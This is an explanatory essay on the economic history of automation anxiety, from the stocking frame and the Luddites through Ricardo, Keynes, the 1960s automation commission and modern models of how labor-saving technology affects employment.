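# Automation anxiety in history: what farming and manufacturing show about machines and job loss

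## How can a labor-saving machine both destroy and create jobs?

Automation anxiety is the fear, public or expert, that machines will take away people's jobs, their wages or the value of their skills. In *The Economics of Technological Change*, Krugman (2026) traces both the fear and the first attempts to model it to the early Industrial Revolution, more than two centuries ago. People fear technological unemployment, which is joblessness or underemployment that arises when machines replace work faster than other work appears. In the extreme case it is permanent, because machines do everything an employer might pay a person to do. Schneider and Vipond (2023) note in *The Past and Future of Work* that Aristotle, David Ricardo, Karl Marx and John Maynard Keynes all wrote about that possibility.

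Much of the argument relies on historical analogy, the claim that a new technology will affect work as a named earlier one did. Such claims are common in the business press. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* goes from tractors to electric motors to cash machines, then asks whether artificial intelligence will fit the pattern. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*, reports on a Bank of America study that relies on one statistic, that 60 percent of today's American jobs did not exist in 1940. Schneider and Vipond think that most history of this kind is superficial and leaves people too optimistic. They also worry that if the coming wave is as big as technologists claim, the First Industrial Revolution (roughly 1750 to 1850) may be the only precedent of similar scale. In their view, an economist in 1750 would have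 failed to foresee the following century even with excellent recent data and modern statistical tools.

An analogy needs an outcome as well as a precedent, though, and "jobs" can mean at least four things:

- total employment, the number of jobs in the whole economy;
- employment in the occupation that the machine enters;
- the fate of the incumbents, the people already in that occupation when the machine arrives;
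- openings for entrants, the people (usually young) who would have joined the occupation later.

An invented town has 50,000 jobs, 1,000 of them making lamps by hand. Then a lamp-making machine arrives. Ten years later the town has 52,000 jobs, because cheap lamps left households with money to spend on other things. The new lamp factory employs 600 people, of whom only 200 used to make lamps by hand and 400 were hired in their teens and twenties. Of the other 800 hand workers, 500 found different jobs at about two-thirds of their old pay, and 300 never worked again.

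Total employment in the town rose by 4 percent, but employment in lamp making fell by 40 percent. The decade was a disaster for existing lamp makers. New workers did all right, because the factory offered 400 jobs. Without the machine, retirements would have opened about 330 lamp-making jobs over the decade, assuming thirty-year careers. People could therefore cite the town's figures accurately to argue either that machines create jobs or that they ruin workers.

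People arguing about automation often shift between these outcomes without noting the difference. The Quartz article says "displaced agricultural workers and their descendants" moved into factories, services and new professions. That fairly describes the American economy, but a grandchild's career as a dentist is no evidence about what happened to a farmhand displaced at fifty.

### The arithmetic of cheaper goods

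A machine that needs fewer workers per lamp or per yard of cloth can still raise the total number of workers. The usual explanation is its effect on the product's price. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) gives a short derivation.

Let A be output per worker and L the number of workers in the industry, so that output is A × L. Assume that labor is the only cost and that competition passes every saving on to buyers. The price of a yard of cloth is then the wage that goes into it, p = w/A, where w is the wage. Buyers want some quantity D(p) at that price. Set what they buy equal to what the industry makes, and

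L = D(p)/A.

Output per worker now acts on employment twice. It sits in the denominator, where a bigger A means fewer workers for a given quantity of cloth. It also sits inside the price, where a bigger A means cheaper cloth and so more cloth sold. Which of them wins depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If e is constant, D(p) is proportional to p^(−e). Substituting w/A for the price and holding the wage fixed leaves

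L proportional to A^(e−1).

So employment grows with productivity if e is above 1, shrinks if e is below 1, and stays put if e is exactly 1. Suppose a machine lets each worker make four times as much, so that the price drops to a quarter:

| Price elasticity e | Quantity sold | Employment, 4^(e−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 times as much | doubles |
| 1 | 4 times as much | unchanged |
| 0.2 | about 1.3 times as much | falls to about a third |

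If labor is the only cost, the industry's wage bill equals its revenue, so the number of jobs rises and falls with the total amount buyers spend on the product. When the price of cloth drops to a quarter of what it was, jobs increase only if people end up spending more on cloth altogether.

Contrary to a common intuition, faster technical change need not be worse for jobs. Bessen writes in *Automation and jobs* that the elasticity of demand determines whether employment rises or falls, while productivity growth determines only how fast. If the elasticity is 1.5, a sixteenfold rise in output per worker quadruples employment. If it is 0.2, the same rise cuts employment to about a ninth of its original level.

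The formula leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions can reverse the result. The most important omission is probably costs other than wages. Suppose wages are 40 percent of the cost of cloth and the rest goes on cotton, fuel and machinery, which get no cheaper. Quadrupling output per worker then cuts the price by 30 percent instead of 75. At an elasticity of 1.5, which doubled employment in the earlier example, sales rise by about 70 percent. Since each worker makes four times as much, employment falls to 43 percent of its old level. The elasticity would have to be nearly 4 to keep employment level.

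Market power also tends to reduce employment, because a monopolist who keeps the old price sells no more cloth and needs only a quarter of the workers. Rising incomes tend to increase employment, since richer people buy more at any given price. With trade, how much a country's workers make no longer depends only on how much its people buy. Bessen also lists close substitutes, the business cycle, and new products that create their own demand.

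The derivation also assumes that people still work in the industry. If a machine replaces them all, L is zero whatever the elasticity. Historically, this has rarely happened. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service (boardinghouse keepers) or because a different technology made it obsolete (telegraph operators). This distinction matters for economists' models, but telegraph operators still lost their jobs to technology.

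### Why growing industries later shrank

In American cotton, steel and car making, productivity and employment rose together for long periods. Output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold over the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which would have required more than three times as many workers. Production jobs later fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011 in American mills weaving broad cloth, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in primary steel. Imports explain part of the decline, especially in the later decades, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. Productivity was not growing much faster than before, but buyers were responding to it differently.

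Bessen's explanation is that demand became saturated. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothes, and cloth was expensive because so much of it came from slow work at home. When the price fell, people bought second and third sets. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, so a further drop in price sold only some extra curtains and upholstery.

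The model behind this is based on an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that people put a good to many uses of differing value, and that each fall in price adds uses that were not worth it before. Buyers purchase cloth for every use worth more than its price. Suppose, for simplicity, that the uses are spread evenly in value between nothing and $10 a yard. The elasticity of demand at price p is then p/(10 − p), which is 4 at $8, 1 at $5 and a quarter at $2. Employment is proportional to spending, p × (10 − p), so it is 16 units at $8, 25 at $5 and 16 again at $2. As machinery steadily improves and the price falls, employment rises and then falls, with nothing else changing. Bessen proves that the elasticity crosses 1 in the same way if the values follow a normal, lognormal or exponential distribution.

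The elasticities he estimates from the historical data fall steeply, from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Employment in the three industries peaked at very different times. Car employment peaked nearly a century after textile employment, as Bessen (2017) observes in *Automation and Jobs*, a longer working paper on the same material, so no single shock to manufacturing can account for all three declines.

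Two older explanations of industrial decline do worse at explaining why industrial jobs grew before they declined. William Baumol argued in 1967 that manufacturing sheds workers because its productivity grows faster than that of services. But cotton productivity grew by 3 percent a year between 1820 and 1900, faster than productivity in corn, oats or wheat, and cotton jobs multiplied while farming's share of employment fell. The other explanation is that households spend a smaller share of their budgets on necessities as they get richer. If cloth is a necessity, it is hard to see why demand for it soared as incomes rose in the nineteenth century. Prices also changed far more than incomes did. American income per head rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, while output per hour in cotton rose more than eight hundredfold.

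The fitted demand curves follow the data very closely, with an R-squared of 0.98 or higher, but this is weaker evidence for the saturation account than it looks. Consumption and productivity both rose for generations, and many smooth curves with a bend would fit two such series. Bessen himself calls the elasticities very rough. A better test is the account's prediction about computers. If demand for factory goods is closer to saturation than demand for services, computers should have led to more job losses in manufacturing than elsewhere. Using industry data for 1984 to 2007, Bessen found that computer use was associated with significant job losses in manufacturing and a weak increase in employment in other industries. This is a correlation across industries, but it matches the prediction.

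Bank tellers, perhaps the optimists' favorite example, show how much the answer depends on the period considered. According to the Quartz article, which draws on an earlier piece by Bessen, cash machines cut the number of tellers in the average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43 percent more of them in urban areas. In Lichtenberg's account of the Bank of America study, total teller employment rose as a result. Multiplying the urban figures, however, gives about 7 percent fewer teller jobs, a remarkably small loss for an occupation whose main task a machine had taken over. Mobile banking then let customers bank without visiting a branch, and teller employment has since "fallen off a cliff", according to the essayist David Oks, whom Lichtenberg also quotes.

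L is the number of jobs in an industry, so it can double even if every original worker is replaced. Bessen makes this clear, and argues that the real policy problem is helping workers when automation forces them to change industries, learn new skills and sometimes move to another town.

### Machines that take over tasks

Output per worker is also a crude way to describe a machine. A faster keyboard helps a clerk type more letters, while a program that sends the letters by itself removes the typing from the clerk's job. Both raise output per worker, so the formula doesn't distinguish between them. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) instead divides work into tasks done by people and tasks done by machines, and traces three effects of technology on the demand for labor.

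Displacement happens when employers move a task from people to machines. Workers then do a smaller part of production and receive a smaller share of its value. The productivity effect is a more general form of the one described on the previous pages. Production gets cheaper, people buy more, and demand rises for the tasks humans still do, in the same industry or others. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines. In the model, these tasks always raise both labor's share of income and the demand for labor.

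Suppose an industry produces $100 million of value through ten equally valuable tasks, and people do eight of them, so workers earn $80 million. If machines take over two of the eight, workers' share falls to 60 percent, and output would have to grow by a third, to $133 million, to bring their pay back to $80 million. If the machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers were, output might grow to only $110 million, and workers' pay would fall to $66 million. If two new tasks then appear that only people can do, workers have eight tasks out of twelve, and their pay recovers to about $73 million with output unchanged.

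The worry is that a machine will be good enough to replace workers but not good enough to make anything much cheaper. Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson call this "so-so automation." Quartz cites their example of the self-checkout till: the shop employs fewer cashiers and customers do the scanning, but groceries cost the same. A much more productive machine can be better for workers because it produces savings that people go on to spend, which can create jobs.

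Using American industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that employment grew more slowly over the three decades before their paper because displacement sped up (especially in manufacturing), reinstatement weakened and productivity growth slowed. They inferred changes in tasks from industry-level figures rather than observing them directly, so the result depends on how well those figures represent tasks. If the result is right, the balance between displacement and reinstatement varies from one period to another, and an average over two centuries is a poor guide to any particular thirty years.

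The task model also complicates a standard reply to automation anxiety. In 1891 the British economist David Schloss mocked what he called the theory of the Lump of Labour, which he said rests on the "untenable supposition that a fixed amount of work exists". Economists have used the phrase "lump of labor fallacy" ever since against people who worry about machines, immigrants or longer working hours. The modern argument is that higher productivity makes people richer, richer people want more things, and their wants have no limit, so there will always be more work.

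*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reasoning has a gap, because demand for labor keeps pace with productivity only if labor's share of income holds steady. That share was steady for much of the twentieth century, but since the early 2000s it has fallen by about 6 percentage points in the United States, roughly a tenth of its earlier level. People can keep wanting more things while machines, rather than workers, make them. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1983, and we can explain why farms stopped keeping horses without assuming that there was a fixed amount of plowing to do.

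Schloss was right that the amount of work is not fixed, and the record so far supports him on total employment. Schneider and Vipond, who are not optimists, accept that more jobs have appeared than disappeared over the last two hundred years. But his argument addresses only total employment, which is one of the four outcomes. A lamp maker can expect a machine to end lamp making by hand without assuming that the amount of work is fixed.

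### Where new work comes from, and who gets it

This account depends heavily on reinstatement, so it matters whether anyone can observe it. The best-known attempt is *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 60 percent figure in the Bank of America study.

Americans describe their jobs in their own words on the census, and coders sort the answers using an index of about 35,000 occupational titles. When coders keep meeting a description that fits no existing title, they refer it to managers, who add a title if the work looks distinct and common enough. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. The researchers compared successive editions from 1940 to 2018, discarded titles that merely reworded old ones, and kept those that seemed to name new kinds of work.

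The census does not publish how many people hold each of these fine-grained titles, so the researchers estimated the share of workers in new ones. If 10 of the 200 titles within a broader occupation are new, they assume that 5 percent of its workers do new work. Summed across occupations, these estimates put roughly 60 percent of American workers in 2018 in titles added to the index since 1940. The share is 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production jobs.

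"60 percent of jobs didn't exist in 1940" is a loose paraphrase of that finding. The figure is a share of job titles weighted by employment, not a count of people. A new title usually marks a new specialty within older work, or a niche that has grown large enough to notice. People poured wine in restaurants well before that work got its own title in 2010, and people painted nails before fingernail technicians got a title in 2000. The index also can't be used to subtract vanished work from new work, because the Census Bureau does not systematically delete obsolete titles. The figure doesn't show that technology created the jobs (tastes, incomes and an aging population created many of them), or that anybody who lost an old job got a new one.

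For their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues counted workers in new kinds of work directly, by matching people's own job descriptions in confidential census survey records to the index. They found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 were in kinds of work introduced since 1970. The older method gives about one in three for the same question, so its estimate of 60 percent since 1940 is likely too high, though nobody has measured by how much. The 18.3 percent can't replace the 60 percent because the two figures have different starting dates. Shrinking the 60 in proportion would also be wrong, because the matching was deliberately strict about what counts as new, and because the older method probably errs most on the newest titles, which it assumes have their full share of workers as soon as they enter the index.

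In the 2024 paper, Autor and colleagues studied what makes occupations grow or shrink by comparing the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations. They labeled patents automation if they resembled the tasks people perform and augmentation if they resembled what an occupation produces, reasoning that a better product calls for more expertise. An automatic mail processor counts as automation for mail handlers, while a new way to strengthen fingernails counts as augmentation for nail technicians. Both kinds of patent tend to cluster in the same occupations, but they had opposite effects on employment. Ten percent more exposure to augmentation raised employment growth in an occupation by about 0.36 percent over a decade, while ten percent more exposure to automation lowered it by about 0.42 percent. New job titles followed augmentation but not automation.

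Those estimates rely on an instrumental variable, a factor that influences which technologies reach an occupation but affects its employment in no other way. The variable is the flow of breakthrough patents two decades earlier, so the estimates are valid only if old breakthroughs affect today's jobs solely through later patents. Automation also appears to have hurt employment more since 1980 than in the previous forty years, but the instrumental estimates for the earlier period are imprecise, and the researchers warn that their measures cannot support a firm conclusion. If the inventions that eliminate work are indeed different from those that create it, automation does not necessarily bring its own replacement jobs. New work came from those other inventions and from growing demand, which may not arrive at the same time as automation.

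The kinds of jobs in which new work appears have also changed. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in factory and clerical jobs with middling pay. Since then, it has been mostly in well-paid professions, and for people without a college education, mostly in low-paid personal and health services. A worker who lost a factory job in 1990 could therefore find that the new occupations within reach paid less.

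The 2026 paper is more useful on incumbents and entrants because it uses data on individuals. Workers under thirty are the most likely to do new work, and those aged 55 to 64 are the least likely. More educated people are also more likely to do it, even within the same detailed occupation. People in new work earn about 2 percent more than similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, and nearly 4 percent more when the new work is tied to technology. Autor and colleagues also used linked census records to follow the same people from 1940 to 1950. Of those in long-established kinds of work in 1940, 7.2 percent were in new work ten years later, compared with 19 percent of those already in new work in 1940.

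These findings are consistent with reinstatement mostly helping entrants and people who already have some access to the new work, but the same paper includes a counterexample. During the Second World War, the US government financed large factories in some counties but not in others that were otherwise comparable. By 1950, new work's share of employment was about a third of a percentage point higher in the counties with factories, and people who had lived there before the war were 0.4 percentage points more likely to be doing new work. The effect is small compared with the national share of about 7 percent, but these people were already working in those counties in 1940, and a surge in local demand opened new occupations to them.

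## What did earlier alarms about machines predict, and what followed?

Lists of old alarms about machines are common in the debate about AI, but several people on the usual lists did not predict mass unemployment. Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI* recounts one list that the economist Erik Hurst gave in a 2026 talk. It ran from Elizabeth I, who refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589, through John Maynard Keynes in 1930, to John F. Kennedy in 1960. Hurst then made a fairly cautious argument about AI, but other people use such lists to argue that someone is always predicting mass unemployment and is always wrong. To check that claim, it helps to know what each person predicted, for whom and by when.

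Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, distinguish three worries people have had about technology. The first is that machines will replace workers and leave them unemployed or poorer, at least for a while. The second is that technology will degrade work, or degrade people by leaving them without any. The third is that innovation will dry up and growth will stop. The first and third are nearly opposite, yet Americans voiced both in the 1930s, when some blamed the Depression on machines and the economist Alvin Hansen argued that technological innovation was exhausted.

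Over time, the worry has shifted from degrading work to the lack of work. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations becomes about as stupid as a person can be. In Kurt Vonnegut's 1952 novel *Player Piano*, people suffer because machines have left them with nothing to do. Mokyr and colleagues point out that critics of the early factories complained about long hours, which suggests that machines were not leaving everyone idle.

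### Elizabeth I and the stocking frame

William Lee, who may have been a Nottinghamshire clergyman, invented the stocking frame in 1589. It knitted stockings by imitating the movements of hand knitters. In the familiar story, Elizabeth I refused him a patent because the machine would put her poor subjects out of work and make them beggars. The World Bank's 2019 *World Development Report* repeats the story, and so do Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in their 2012 book *Why Nations Fail*.

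In Conversable Economist's *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019), Timothy Taylor tried to find out where the queen's words came from. The World Bank's footnote led him to a county history, but he could not find the words there. The citation in *Why Nations Fail* led him to a village website that tells Lee's life story in the first person, as if he had written it. The underlying source appears to be Gravenor Henson's 1831 history of the framework knitters, published more than two centuries after the event. Henson got the story from old stocking makers who had begun their apprenticeships in the early 1700s.

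Henson was also a trade union leader who wanted the government to regulate the hosiery trade and protect its wages, so the story of a queen who put knitters' jobs first gave him a convenient precedent. Merchants and Mechanics' *Why Nations Fail* (2017), a critical essay on the book, quotes the historian Joan Thirsk, who found no documentary evidence for the story and suspected "a garbled version of the truth".

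Even in Henson's telling, jobs are only one of the queen's reasons. She is disappointed that the machine makes woollen stockings, and says she might have granted a patent for silk ones, since that would have affected few people. She also objects to giving one man a monopoly over everybody's stockings. Parliament was already angry about monopolies, because courtiers held them on more than a hundred goods, including salt and iron.

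The refusal, whatever its reason, did not stop the stocking frame from spreading. London had 400 to 500 frames by 1644 and 1,400 by 1700, and England had 14,000 by 1750, according to Merchants and Mechanics. Operating them became an occupation. If the queen did predict ruin, she was wrong about the stocking trade as a whole, but the number of frames doesn't show what happened to the hand knitters.

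### What the Luddites demanded

By 1811 framework knitters were breaking frames. The Luddites, named after a mythical commander, Ned Ludd, were mostly skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) dates their attacks from March 1811 to April 1817, with the worst between 1811 and 1813.

The Nottinghamshire knitters worked on stocking frames and had no objection to them. They objected to wide frames, on which employers made large pieces of cheap fabric to cut and sew into stockings, instead of knitting each stocking in one piece. They also objected to employers hiring "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. In December 1811 they negotiated publicly with the hosiers to restore earlier wages, piece rates and frame rents, but the talks failed.

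The knitters' declaration of 1 January 1812, reprinted as *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, reads more like a set of trade regulations than an attack on technology. It cites a royal charter that, in the knitters' view, gave them the right to destroy frames making fraudulent goods. It threatens frames that produce "spurious articles", whose owners pay less than the agreed prices, or whose workers are not paid in coin. It does not threaten ordinary frames whose owners pay the agreed rate. An earlier proclamation, dated 23 December 1811 and transcribed in The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, threatens informers with death.

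Opposition to the machines themselves was stronger in Yorkshire. Croppers there trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with handheld shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, and the shearing frame let less skilled workers do the job. Mokyr and colleagues think later writers greatly exaggerated the role of fear of replacement in these riots, but they make an exception for the croppers. They see the machines in Lancashire as a convenient target in a wider dispute between industrialists and workers, and they say much the same of the later Swing riots on English farms.

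The Luddites predicted the imminent ruin of their own trades, but none of their demands contains a forecast about total employment. Mokyr and colleagues conclude that machinery did not impoverish workers as the Luddites had feared, and that mass technological unemployment did not occur. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, disputes the second point, citing hand spinners as a counterexample. But Mokyr and colleagues also report that factories wiped out the small workshops of the frame knitters and handloom weavers "quite rapidly" after 1815, and that most such domestic workers' incomes fell while factory wages rose. The Luddites were therefore largely right about their own trades, though wrong about workers in general, about whom they had said little.

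### Ricardo changes his mind

The first two editions of Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* did not discuss the harm machines might do. In the third edition, published in 1821, he added a chapter on machinery, where he wrote that he had changed his mind and that the workers' belief that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

Ricardo's old view was close to what most economists would say today. Suppose a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, while demand for stockings only doubles. Some stocking makers lose their jobs, but the money that paid them still exists, and its owner will use it to hire people to make something else. Ricardo later thought the money might no longer exist.

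His example is an employer with £20,000 of capital, £7,000 of it in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities that support the workers for a year. Each year the workers produce necessities worth £15,000. The employer consumes £2,000 of this as profit and uses the other £13,000 to employ them again.

One year he has half the workers build a machine while the other half produce necessities as usual. At the end of the year he owns a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the necessities, which leaves only £5,500 to support workers the following year.

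| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine | none | £7,500 |
| Fund for employing workers | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Annual profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Annual output | £15,000 | £7,500 |

The employer is no worse off, because with the machine his smaller workforce produces £7,500 a year, enough to replace the £5,500 and give him the same profit. But the fund for employing people has shrunk by 58 percent, and most of the workers have no job. They lose their jobs because half of them spent a year making a machine instead of the goods that would have supported them the next year, not because demand for the product is weak.

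Ricardo showed that a machine could be profitable and still reduce the demand for labor. His argument depends on the idea, common at the time, that employers pay wages out of a stock of goods saved in advance. It also imagines a sudden invention, and he acknowledged that real machines arrive gradually and that employers mostly pay for them out of new savings. He expected cheaper goods to let employers save more, so that the demand for labor would recover in time. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain. He gave no date and no number of unemployed, so his argument can't be tested as a forecast.

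Other economists accepted the logic but doubted that it mattered much. McCulloch, in *Political Economy* (1830), held that improvements in machinery usually increase the demand for labor. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), allowed only two cases in which machines could lower the general level of wages. One was Ricardo's, where people build machines instead of making goods for workers. The other was a machine that consumes what workers would have consumed, and consumes more than it produces. Ricardo gave a similar example of a farmer who feeds horses the food that used to support fifty men. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, used modern production theory to identify two sets of assumptions under which Ricardo's basic example works, so it was not simply a mistake.

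British employment did not collapse, and by the late nineteenth century economists outside the Marxist tradition had mostly dropped the subject. Mokyr and colleagues quote Arthur Hadley, later president of Yale, who observed in 1896 that employment had grown conspicuously in the industries where machinery had improved most. That fits the growth phase Bessen found in cotton and steel. The optimists' case is weaker on pay, because by many estimates wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity gains.

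### Keynes and the Depression

The next big wave of alarm began before the Depression. In 1927 James Davis, the US labor secretary, asked whether automatic machinery would leave the country with "chronic and increasing unemployment". ITIF, a think tank that favors faster innovation, quotes him in *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future*, a collection of past alarms. The New Republic's *Labor Response to Machines* (1927) observed that American factory employment had been falling while productivity rose, and that the decline had started before output fell. In Congress, Senator Robert Wagner proposed better unemployment statistics, a network of job exchanges and a federal office to anticipate new technology, according to Holmes (2024) in *Chasing policies, chasing jobs, chasing automation*. Wagner wanted to help both the "technologically" and the "cyclically" unemployed.

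People often list Keynes among the alarmists because of one passage in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), where he called technological unemployment "a new disease". In the next paragraph, he called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". The essay argues against pessimism, and most of it is about how people will fill their time once they are rich.

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), Keynes predicted that by about 2030 living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, assuming no important wars and no important growth in population. The forecast has held up well, even though there were major wars and the population grew substantially. Income per head in Britain and the United States is already more than four times its 1930 level.

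Keynes was much less accurate about working hours. He suggested that people might share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. This was a less eccentric idea in 1930 than it seems now. Mokyr and colleagues note that the American manufacturing week had fallen from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and that the same trend would have brought it to about 25 hours by 2015. Annual hours per employee across the industrialized West did fall from about 2,950 in 1870 to about 1,500 in 1998, but that is still 29 hours a week, averaged over all 52 weeks. In Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, argues that Keynes failed to foresee that the well-off would take most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, leaving most workers without the income that would have let them work less.

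As the Depression deepened, more people blamed machines for it. The mayor of Palo Alto wrote to President Herbert Hoover that a "Frankenstein monster" of industrial technology was devouring civilization, according to an essay reposted by Portside. In 1932 and 1933, the Technocracy movement attracted wide attention by arguing that productivity had grown faster than the economy's capacity to provide jobs. Others called for a "science holiday", a pause in research, according to historians at a congressional briefing described by the American Historical Association (2017).

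People who raised these alarms often cited striking ratios. *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress*, published in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine in March 1933, reports that a brick machine in Chicago made 40,000 bricks an hour, while one man had once needed eight hours to make 450. It also reports that seven men cast the pig iron that had formerly taken 60. Such figures describe displacement from a single task. They don't cover the people who built the machines, any extra bricks that people bought because they were cheaper, or what the 53 men did next.

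Professional economists disagreed too. Ewan Clague, who later ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics, predicted in 1935 that industry would continue to displace workers faster than it reabsorbed them. In time, he wrote, the surplus of older workers would be "eliminated by age and death". The adjustment he described would come through new workers entering the labor market, without helping those already in it. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, replied in 1939 that unemployment had little to do with machines, and blamed the price system for failing to create new jobs.

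Later events mostly supported Lonigan's side. American unemployment fell from about 25 percent in 1933 to below 2 percent by 1944. Millions of people were in the military by then, but the rate was still only about 4 percent after they came home. Industry had kept its machines throughout, so if they had caused most of the unemployment, it should have returned when the war orders stopped. According to an Econlib discussion of Amy Sue Bix's history of the debate, Americans largely dropped the issue after 1940.

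### The automation scare of the 1960s

Alarm about machines taking jobs returned under a new name, "automation", which the Ford executive D. S. Harder coined in 1946 after seeing the controls at an engine plant. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted that automatic machines would cause unemployment so severe that the 1930s would look like "a pleasant joke". In 1962 President Kennedy called full employment in an age of automation "the major domestic challenge". The next year John Snyder, the head of U.S. Industries, told the Senate that part of society might be permanently unemployed.

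The best-known document of the period is the Triple Revolution memorandum, which a committee of academics, writers and activists sent to President Lyndon Johnson in 1964. Its title refers to revolutions in automation, weapons and human rights. The committee believed that computers combined with automatic machines would soon produce almost everything with very little labor. Wages would then no longer work as a way to distribute income, so the committee asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. It predicted that total national employment would fall within a fairly short time, which is specific enough to make this one of the few old alarms that could clearly be proved wrong.

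A narrower version of the argument has held up better. In *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, Ben Seligman complained that the economy had grown by as much as 6 percent a year without creating jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. He doubted that mature industries such as cars, steel and clothing could sell enough extra goods to replace the jobs they were losing. Bessen made essentially the same argument about saturated demand several decades later, and American steel did go on to lose most of its production jobs.

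Congress responded to the alarm in August 1964 by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that its job was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and that only two of its fourteen members were economists. The economy provided much of the evidence against that fear. Unemployment fell from about 5.0 percent when Johnson signed the law to 3.8 percent when the commission reported in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist (2014). Employers added more than ten million jobs between 1964 and 1970.

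*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, rejected the memorandum's diagnosis. The commission held that technology eliminates particular jobs but not the need for work, and that high unemployment had come mainly from weak demand. It still took displacement seriously. Holmes lists among its recommendations fourteen years of free public education, a basic income, a program of public works, and investment in depressed areas. The commission is remembered for calming people down, but it endorsed the memorandum's most radical proposal, the basic income. By 1966, though, the country's attention had moved to Vietnam and inflation.

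### Did the alarms follow machines or slumps?

Mokyr and colleagues observe that worries about technology have often appeared when growth was weak. The 1930s are the obvious case, and the worries returned in the mid-1970s and after the 2008 financial crisis. The Luddites also fit this pattern. Binfield argues that their main problems were expensive food and the loss of foreign markets to wartime trade restrictions, rather than machines. The machines remained, but the attacks ended after the government lifted the restrictions and sent in soldiers and spies, some employers made concessions, and food prices eased.

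Other cases fit the pattern badly. Davis and The New Republic voiced concern in 1927, two years before the crash. A reader's bibliography in Time's *Letters, Jan. 9, 1933* lists academic work on the subject from August 1929. Congress created the automation commission during a boom, although unemployment was still above the 4 percent that the president's economic advisers considered normal.

Most plausibly, new machines start the worry and slumps spread it, since machines arrive in good years too and unemployed people want an explanation. This view rests on a handful of famous episodes. A proper test would count the alarms in every year, including quiet years, and compare them with unemployment. An alarm raised during a slump can still be correct. Machines can take jobs then too, and the workers who lose them have fewer other jobs to turn to than they would in a boom.

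### Forecasts with numbers and dates

Most of these alarms are too vague to check, but some later ones are precise enough. Wassily Leontief said in 1983 that over the next 30 to 40 years many people would lose their jobs to machines, creating "massive problems of unemployment". Forty years later, American unemployment was below 4 percent. Mokyr and colleagues also recall that Jeremy Rifkin, in a 1995 book, approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years as little as 2 percent of the world's workforce would be needed to produce all the goods people wanted. In 2025, farming alone still occupied roughly a quarter of the world's workers.

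The most famous number is 47 percent, from *The Future of Employment*, which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published in 2013. Given the method behind it, the number is not a forecast that nearly half of American jobs would disappear, though people often quote it as one.

Frey and Osborne started with 702 occupations and a US government database that describes the skills and tasks in each. They asked a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 of the occupations as automatable or not, given the technology of the time and plenty of data. They then picked nine features of jobs that they thought were hard for machines, covering dexterity and cramped workspaces, originality and artistic skill, and social abilities such as persuasion, negotiation and caring for others. They used the 70 labeled occupations to fit a statistical model of how these features related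 to the labels, and used the model to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations with a probability above 70 percent made up 47 percent of American employment.

The number is therefore the share of people working in occupations that resemble the ones a group of experts considered automatable. Frey and Osborne wrote that automation might be possible over "perhaps a decade or two", which means between about 2023 and 2033. They did not try to estimate how many jobs would be lost. Wages, the cost of machines, regulation and customers' preferences could delay or prevent automation. Their calculation also left out new jobs.

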